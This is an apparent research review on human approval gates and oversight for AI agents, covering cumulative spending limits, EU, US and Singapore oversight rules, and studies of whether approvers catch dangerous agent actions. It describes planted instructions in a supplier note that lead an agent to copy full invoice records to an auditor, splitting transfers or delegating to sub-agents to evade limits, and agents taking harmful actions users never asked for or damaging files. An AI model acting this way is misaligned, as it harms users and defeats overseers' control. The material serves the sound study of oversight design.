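Deciding when to interrupt an agent seems harder still. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three people to mark where someone should have stepped in during a 56-action debugging run. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action appeared on all three lists. Their agreement score was 0.047, barely above chance, though it comes from a single run.

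This suggests that approval tiers should separate the facts about an action from the decision about its risk. People or software can record facts, such as whether a tool sends money outside the company. Someone responsible for the losses then has to choose the approval threshold, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends. If several reviewers rate "risk" without an agreed threshold, their ratings mostly reflect how cautious they are.

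### Small actions that add up

Like Shajari's $20,000 threshold, the asking rule checks each action separately and doesn't limit the total. It would let an agent make 200 payments of $900 in a day.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk at most $250,000 over a trading day. When a supplier's prices jumped, many agents bought at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. With 1,000 agents, its exposure reached 48 times the limit.

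The proposed solution is a cumulative limit, a running total shared by all the agents. Before an order goes through, software estimates how much of the order's value the company might be unable to recover and adds that to the total. If the total would exceed the limit, the software blocks the order. No simulated run exceeded the limit under this system.

The shared total also makes it harder to evade the rules by splitting up a purchase. When an attacker divided a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the individual checks let all of it through, but the shared limit allowed only $459,000, however small the pieces were. An alarm that stopped the agents after losses reached the limit was less effective because the money had already gone.

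This protection may have blocked some good purchases. The budget allowed all the routine orders before the price jump but only 14% of those in the sudden rush. The protection also depends on accurate estimates. If the software wrongly treats a final payment as refundable, or if many losses have the same cause, the company can lose more than the running total.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that uses up its cumulative budget asks its owner for permission instead of being refused. The same $900 payment might run automatically in the morning and need approval in the afternoon if other actions have used up the budget by then. The budget has to be large enough for the agent to be useful but small enough to offer protection. An attacker could also use up the budget on purpose to block legitimate work.

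An agent could also get around its budget by delegating work if each sub-agent received a fresh budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) prevents this by counting what the parent has already used against every sub-agent's budget.

Spending limits don't stop harmless steps from combining into a leak. In an example from *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), one agent reads a file and another copies its contents into a chat. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* addresses part of this problem by tracking what happens during a session. Once an agent has handled both untrusted material and private data, it can't publish anything without special permission. This could stop a planted instruction from leaking customer records, but a developer with a legitimate reason to move private code to a public store would also need the owner's approval or a separate session that received only a cleaned version of the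 code.

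## What do laws and high-stakes professions already require?

A company can't always choose its approval tiers, because a law, a contract or a professional rule may already have set them. Most of these rules are older than AI agents. Many require only that a person be able to step in, which is weaker than requiring approval before an action.

### The EU's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets human oversight rules only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, and much less on how serious any one action is. Article 14 therefore covers a tool that ranks job applicants, even if a recruiter can easily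 correct the ranking, but probably not the payments agent, even though it could delete a production database.

The main duty falls on whoever builds the system. The text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar means. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

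None of this requires approval before every action. A system might comply if it acts immediately and notifies a supervisor who can undo the result, so tier 2 of the reference ladder could be enough. But the Act requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, which arguably means an approval gate for irreversible actions, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, which is dual approval (tier 5). This is also what Safin and Balta call a checkpoint, a pause at a fixed step however confident the system is. They contrast it with escalation, where the agent decides when to stop and ask.

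Requiring the two checks to be separate should help, since a second reviewer who just agrees with the first adds little. But the Act's explanatory recital, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, allows both people to come from one organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. Both could also be looking at the same poor photograph. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate, though these are some of the fields where a false match could do the most harm.

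Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The dates are now:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

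Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the duty unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

How regulators will test compliance is still open. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Experiments are needed to find out whether people press a stop button in time, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

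### When a decision about a person is "solely" automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is the usual example. Paying a supplier company's invoice would not normally count.

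Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. On the ladder, the default is tier 4, where a human decides before anything takes effect. The exceptions lower this to tier 2 with a right of appeal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

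Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve" on every refusal. For human review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency had calculated a score and a bank had then refused a loan, so SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if the payments agent recommended cutting off customers' credit and the finance manager almost always agreed, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision, even with the manager's name on the form.

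### Human judgment over the use of force

The U.S. Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The description below is of the 2023 text.

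The central requirement of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive defines neither the appropriate level nor who determines it. In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, the US government defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances in which a weapon operates.

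The directive's definitions are more useful for comparison with approval tiers. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which is close to tier 4. An operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets while a person watches and can intervene, which is closest to tier 3. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human intervention once activated.

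Unless an exception or waiver applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Their approval covers the weapon and the conditions of its use, rather than each attack. It works like a standing rule and has the same weakness, because the people who approve the weapon don't see the particular case.

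An operator's approval of a target can go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. OpenClaw's gate handles a similar problem more strictly, since a command fails if the program it calls has changed since the approval.

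The directive also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, the military systems most like the AI agents that companies use. It has no equivalent of tier 6. According to Breaking Defense, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

Congress may bar autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require ways to intervene in or end an attack, and records of how a system selected its targets. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

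### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's guidance deals with approval for AI agents directly. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to require approval in four situations:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
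- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's job, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits that users set**, such as a maximum price for a purchase.

Most of these fit tier 4, but the framework is inconsistent about payments. Its list of irreversible actions includes payments of any size, so even the $900 invoice would need approval. Elsewhere it describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The second version is more practical and closer to the result of weighing the expected loss against the burden of asking.

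Under the framework, an action should not run if the approvers are unreachable or if no policy covers it. The framework also recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk plain, and that approvers write a justification before approving or rejecting a high-risk action. Requiring a justification for rejections could backfire, because a busy manager who has doubts must do extra work to refuse.

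One of IMDA's case studies shows how loosely a company can apply such advice. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The software can still require new approval if a later command looks suspicious, but the developer has approved most commands after the first without seeing what will run.

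American standards work on agents was at an earlier stage in the first half of 2026. NIST, the federal standards agency, consulted on the security of AI agents, and companies replied in March. The consultation set no approval points, but the replies show what developers want. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, while Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity warned of approval fatigue. All three companies sell agents and would benefit from fewer interruptions, but they may still be right about fatigue.

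China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, which Bengio and colleagues also describe, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations. These are ways to stop an agent, but they don't require it to wait for human approval.

### Who signs for a payment

Many banks offer companies dual control, in which one employee enters a transfer and another approves it. American companies have a legal reason to accept, because a customer that turns down a reasonable security procedure can bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted.

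Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that handled money for property sales, could choose whether to require a second person to approve its payments, and it declined this dual control in writing. In 2010 thieves used its login to send $440,000 to Cyprus, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company, not its bank, had to absorb the loss.

EU payment rules require the payer's bank to show the payer the amount and the payee for any online payment that needs strong customer authentication. The authentication code works only for that amount and payee. If a payment goes through without the payer's authorisation, the bank must generally refund it.

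The same rules let banks skip this step for online payments of up to €30, until the payments exempted since the last authentication total more than €100 or number more than five. Banks can also skip it for payments to anyone on the customer's trusted list, but adding someone to that list requires authentication. Regulators thus treat a change of payee as more serious than a routine payment, just as the reference ladder puts a new bank account two tiers above the $900 invoice.

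Agents that shop for people complicate this, because the buyer may be absent when the purchase happens. In 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digitally signed mandates. A shopper who is present gives tier 4 approval by signing for the exact basket and price. A shopper who will be absent signs an instruction in advance that works as a standing rule, with conditions such as a maximum price.

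At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, the human resources director signs a credential before each monthly payroll run. It sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director doesn't approve each salary, so a payment error could still go through if the total stays under the ceiling.

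### Who signs for a prescription or a diagnosis

American hospitals that take Medicare patients must have a responsible practitioner date, time and sign every order. But a nurse may act on a spoken order that the doctor signs later, which is closer to tier 2 than to an approval gate.

Federal rules are stricter for controlled drugs. Before a doctor signs an electronic prescription for one, the software must display the patient's name, the drug, its strength, the quantity and the directions for use. The doctor then signs with two forms of identification, such as a password and a code from a separate device. An assistant can prepare the prescription but cannot sign it, and a pharmacy cannot lawfully dispense the drug without a valid signature. This is tier 4, and the law specifies what the screen must show. The doctor must still judge whether the drug suits the patient, and the screen might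 not show the information needed to decide. Software often adds safety warnings at this point, but doctors override most of them.

American requirements for human review of diagnoses vary. A mammography report must name the physician who interpreted the images. But in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, to give a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Patients with a positive result are sent to an eye specialist, who catches most false alarms, but a missed case isn't checked until the next screening.

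Utah has also tried removing the signature from some prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. Under the pilot's terms at launch, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the software then works alone. This moves an action from tier 4 to a lower tier based on the software's track record. Bengio and colleagues describe the same idea for agents in general, with each agent earning autonomy by proving reliable. Reviewing 250 cases may not reveal serious errors if they are rare. If one renewal in a thousand were dangerous, the first 250 would have about a 78% chance of containing none (0.999²⁵⁰).

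### Who signs for a change to a live system

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card industry imposes by contract. A change to a live system needs documented approval from an authorised person. The business must also record the reason for the change and its effect on security, test the change, and have a plan for returning to a secure state if it fails. When people review custom code before release, the reviewer must be someone other than its author, and management must also approve.

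AI agents make that last rule harder to interpret. If an agent writes the code, the developer who requested it is technically not the author, but still wants the change to go through and may have shaped the whole approach. Someone who had no part in the request would be a better reviewer.

Industrial plants have had similar rules for decades. Under US workplace safety regulations, a plant that handles highly hazardous chemicals needs a written procedure for changing its equipment or processes. Before making a change, the plant must address the technical basis, the effect on safety, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt. This exemption resembles a standing rule, and it depends on someone correctly judging that the parts are equivalent.

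Lockout rules for maintenance require each worker to attach a personal lock to the machine's power switch, and normally only that worker may remove it. The machine can't restart until every lock is off, so a hurried supervisor can't consent on someone else's behalf. Most software approval gates can't guarantee this.

European law is less settled on industrial AI. The July 2026 regulation removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly, leaving it to machinery law. The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI systems intended only to optimise performance, even if a bad decision by one could shut down a production line.

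| Action | Who signs | What they must have seen | Without a signature | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company transfer under dual control | Two employees | The transfer details that the bank displays | The bank doesn't send it | 5 |
| Online payment in the EU | The payer | Amount and payee | The bank refuses it, unless an exemption applies | 4 |
| Controlled-drug prescription in the US | The prescriber | Patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions | The pharmacy may not dispense it | 4 |
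| Attack by a semi-autonomous US weapon | An operator selects the target | The directive gives no fixed list | The weapon may not engage | 4 |
| Change to a live payment-card system | An authorised approver | Reason and security impact | The change breaks the industry's rules | 4 |
| Change at a hazardous chemical plant | Whoever the plant's procedure names | Technical basis, safety effects and duration | The change may not go ahead | 4 |
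| Acting on a remote biometric match in the EU, from December 2027 | Two trained people, separately | Enough to verify the match | Nobody may act on it | 5 |

When an action has only a few relevant facts, as a payment or a prescription does, the rules can list what the approver must see. Such a list is harder to write for an attack or a change to a chemical plant, so those rules rely more on the approver's training and the organisation's procedures. Many of an AI agent's actions are also hard to reduce to a few facts. A finance manager can quickly check an amount and a payee, but would find it harder to assess a request to run an unfamiliar script.

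### Does a required signature make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some protect an official's discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful".

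Green draws on experiments and field studies to claim that people generally cannot provide the oversight that these policies expect of them. They miss the algorithm's errors, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise struggle to defend, because a person is supposedly checking it. If the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify an algorithm publicly, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it.

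The harm from the second step depends on what would happen without the signature. In the earlier example of a $50,000 loss, a weak reviewer was better than none, but forbidding the action was better still. If a law treats approval as sufficient, a company may settle for the weak reviewer and never consider forbidding the action, which is the kind of outcome Green fears. But if the company would otherwise have let the agent act alone, the same law prevents some losses, even with a weak reviewer.

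Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system has an accident, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts largely blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators were responsible for the plant but had misleading information about it. A more recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found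 no basis for criminal charges against the company.

The finance manager could end up in the same position. If the agent takes new bank details from a forged invoice, the manager approves them, and money is lost, the log will show the manager's approval. It may not show that the request left out the old account number or was the sixtieth that day.

### The case for a named approver

One reply to both critics is that a named approver gives victims and investigators someone who must explain the decision. Approval also gives someone the right to refuse, which nobody has if the agent acts alone, and people who know they will have to answer for a decision may look at it more carefully.

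Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when human checks are removed. From 2016 the government's welfare agency used software to compare benefit records with tax data. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, and the agency demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment, largely without the checks that staff had previously made. The method was unlawful and often wrong, especially for people with irregular work, and removing staff from the process let the agency produce wrong debts much faster. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million.

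The case also shows the limits of the reply. A royal commission later found that some staff had recognised the problem and warned their superiors, but the scheme went on. Staff could complain, but they could not hold back a debt notice. If each notice had needed an officer's signature, they could have refused to sign. Managers might then have replaced them with people who would sign, but that would at least have been harder to hide.

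The reply's point about accountability is weaker than it looks. Investigators can start with the named approver, but they may be tempted to stop there. In Choice Escrow's case, responsibility fell on the organisation that had turned down a safeguard, and in the SCHUFA ruling, the court looked past the person who formally made the decision. Both outcomes came from rules that covered more than the final sign-off. A company could store each approval request exactly as the approver saw it, so that investigators could tell a careless approval from one that almost anybody would have given.

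The right to refuse is the stronger part, provided the approver has the authority to use it and doesn't suffer for doing so. How easily the approver can refuse also depends on what happens afterward. If the finance manager rejects a supplier's new bank account, payments keep going to the old one, and a phone call can sort out any mistake. If the manager rejects a payroll run on the last day of the month, nobody gets paid, so the same formal right is much harder to use.

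## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

People often fail to catch dangerous actions. In two experiments from 2026, people who had to approve or refuse an agent's actions stopped between about one in seven and three in four of the harmful ones. The lowest figure comes from the experiment that more closely resembles everyday approval, with many harmless requests and a single dangerous one.

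### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published that experiment in August 2026, when it announced that an automated reviewer would take over most approvals in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

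Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). With this many testers, chance alone would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Counting the testers' refusals as well would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer. So the commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder than average for people to catch too.

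Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the timing was set. If people who clicked quickly were more likely than careful readers to reach their fiftieth request, that could account for part of the drop. Even among testers who saw the command early, about five in six approved it, so a long run of requests can't explain most of the misses.

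The results don't include how often the reviewer blocked safe actions, but it probably did so rarely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions.

### How the design could have affected the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust its automated reviewer. It helped choose what to test and what to publish, and either choice could have widened the gap between people and the reviewer. For example, the dangerous commands may have been the kinds the reviewer was built to block. The announcement gives no examples of these commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. The vendor's role in recording the decisions offers some protection, but not against a favourable choice of commands.

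The testers also had little to lose. Developers who might wipe out a month of their own work have more reason to read a command and are more likely to know which folders matter, so the human catch rate would probably be higher in real work. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

Higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, including 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

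Planting the danger could have skewed the result in either direction. People might do even worse in practice, because a real mistake often looks like a sensible next step and should be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. Real dangers are also probably much rarer than one per session, which gives people less reason to expect them. But some testers may have approved the planted command because it didn't fit the task and looked like a glitch in the study.

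The planted commands may also have been easier for the automated reviewer to catch than real ones. It missed 11% of the planted commands, but in the earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The earlier test used a small sample and an older version of the reviewer, so the difference may not be meaningful. Anthropic also conceded at the time that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

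Seriously harmful actions get past people even when their own systems are at risk. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions with the automated reviewer. The comparison is weak because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

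Modest biases are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, so the reviewer probably catches more of the plainly dangerous commands than a typical user. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that conclusion but points out that 11% still got through. The 13.6% figure is much less certain as an estimate of how a careful person would do with their own production database.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

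In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the figure alone can't prove it, because most requests are harmless and should be approved.

Two reviewers can have nearly the same approval rate even if one catches every harmful request and the other catches none. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who stops every harmful request and 2.9% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of all requests. A reviewer who stops no harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones also approves about 97%.

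Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows they are willing to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the approach, so this doesn't mean they would notice a dangerous command.

The 97% also excludes the many actions that run without anyone being asked to approve them. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

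Asking people directly gives better evidence of carelessness, though they may misjudge their own habits. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). A deleted folder or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code, so even a thorough code review can miss it.

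Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could increase both the number of problems they hear about and the number of requests they approve.

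Some of this inattention is reasonable, since reading a file in a test project deserves less scrutiny than changing a live system. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. Relying on how risky a task feels is dangerous when a request seems routine but isn't.

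### Missing errors while checking

Some people check and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the study's automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. In the remaining two, a defect made the code fail the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

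One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, since the total should then be zero. Rerunning the example that came with the task might not reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on those where they hadn't. They readily noticed the visible failures, but this is weak evidence of vigilance because they couldn't move on until the checks passed.

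Most participants did try to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look over its own work. The 43 misses break down as follows:

- In 29, the participant never tried a check aimed at the task's particular requirements.
- In 5, they tested for a plausible but unrelated problem.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.
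- In 4, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They targeted their checks better without checking more often, and their confidence hardly changed.

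A visible failure may also have made people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved six people, so the drop may not appear in a larger study.

These participants had minutes to work, had written requirements and could run tests, whereas someone approving a command often sees only a line of text and has a task to get back to.

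People who check an agent's finished work can also be misled by how sensible its steps look. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of twelve people each, using an agent that browses the web. One task in the first study was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, which happened six times, the agent estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed.

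In the second study, people judged finished runs, and several who accepted wrong answers said the process seemed "reasonable". They recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the display may not explain the whole difference.

The third study tested an improved version of the list, linked to the full record of the run. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with this version and 72.9% with the ordinary display. The reported averages imply that people rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display helped people find errors faster, but it also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

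### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

Some results are more encouraging. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on 16 web pages, each with a manipulative design such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Participants did eight tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. They could pause the video or skip the task to show disagreement, and letting it play counted as approval.

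People overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people acting alone on 10 of the 16 pages, equally often on four, and less often on two. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped on 14 pages, which matches their table only if the four ties count as improvements. The biggest difference was on the page with the ticked box, where 80% of overseers avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of people acting alone.

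Human oversight explains only part of the avoidance rates. Operator had been the best of six agents in an earlier test, and it sometimes paused to ask the user before doing something sensitive. Participants also often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This avoids the trap but can also stop harmless tasks, and the avoidance rates don't count those false stops.

Overseeing the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed manipulative claims about the others. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Similarly, a finance manager could check the invoice in an approval request without asking whether the agent should have been using that invoice.

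Still, participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. They received few such requests, which may be why they took them seriously.

### Three reasons for a miss

An approver can miss a dangerous action because they didn't look at the request, the request didn't include enough information, or they lacked the expertise to judge the action. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and catch rates alone don't show which cause was responsible.

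*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of the 105, approval was automatic, typically because the user had switched off the requests to avoid answering hundreds of them. A clearer request wouldn't have helped in those 80 cases, because the user made no decision about the action. Reducing the number of requests might have helped, for instance through standing rules, which Yan tested in an experiment with users.

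**Some approval requests gave people too little information to recognize the danger.** This was true in 31 of the 105 reports (six reports had both problems). One request showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so the command alone doesn't reveal the danger. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on one line.

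The two problems can make each other worse, because people have little reason to keep reading uninformative requests. But Zhong and colleagues' counts can't show how often approval works, because most of the reports came from public bug trackers, where people are more likely to describe a lost folder than a deletion they refused.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing information matters. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice records into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Because the auditor is an approved recipient, the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

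Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, and every volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
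| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Adding information cut the share of harmful requests that people approved from 55% to 33%. The further drop to 24% could be due to chance. People still approved about a quarter to a third of the harmful requests with all the relevant facts on the screen, so poor information wasn't the only problem.

Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, which probably put the volunteers on guard. Even with the short description, they stopped 45% of harmful requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The two experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, but a finance manager who sees one forged invoice a year is likely to be less suspicious than these volunteers were.

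**They lacked the expertise.** In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One participant, who accepted code after running the supplied tests, said "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". A more skilled reviewer might have helped more here than extra time or a more detailed request.

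Anthropic's experiment doesn't show which of these causes mattered most. The commands were clearly dangerous, which suggests that many testers didn't read them. The decline over a session also suggests this, since people don't lose expertise after 50 requests. But a danger that is clear to a security engineer may not be clear to every tester, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the testers understood the commands.

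The vendor could have helped separate the causes by showing each tester the command again after the session and asking whether it was safe to run. Testers who now rejected it had probably not looked properly the first time. Those who approved it again either needed more information or didn't know enough to judge it, and showing them the command a third time, with a plain explanation of what it does, could have helped tell which.

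## What happens to attention as approval requests pile up?

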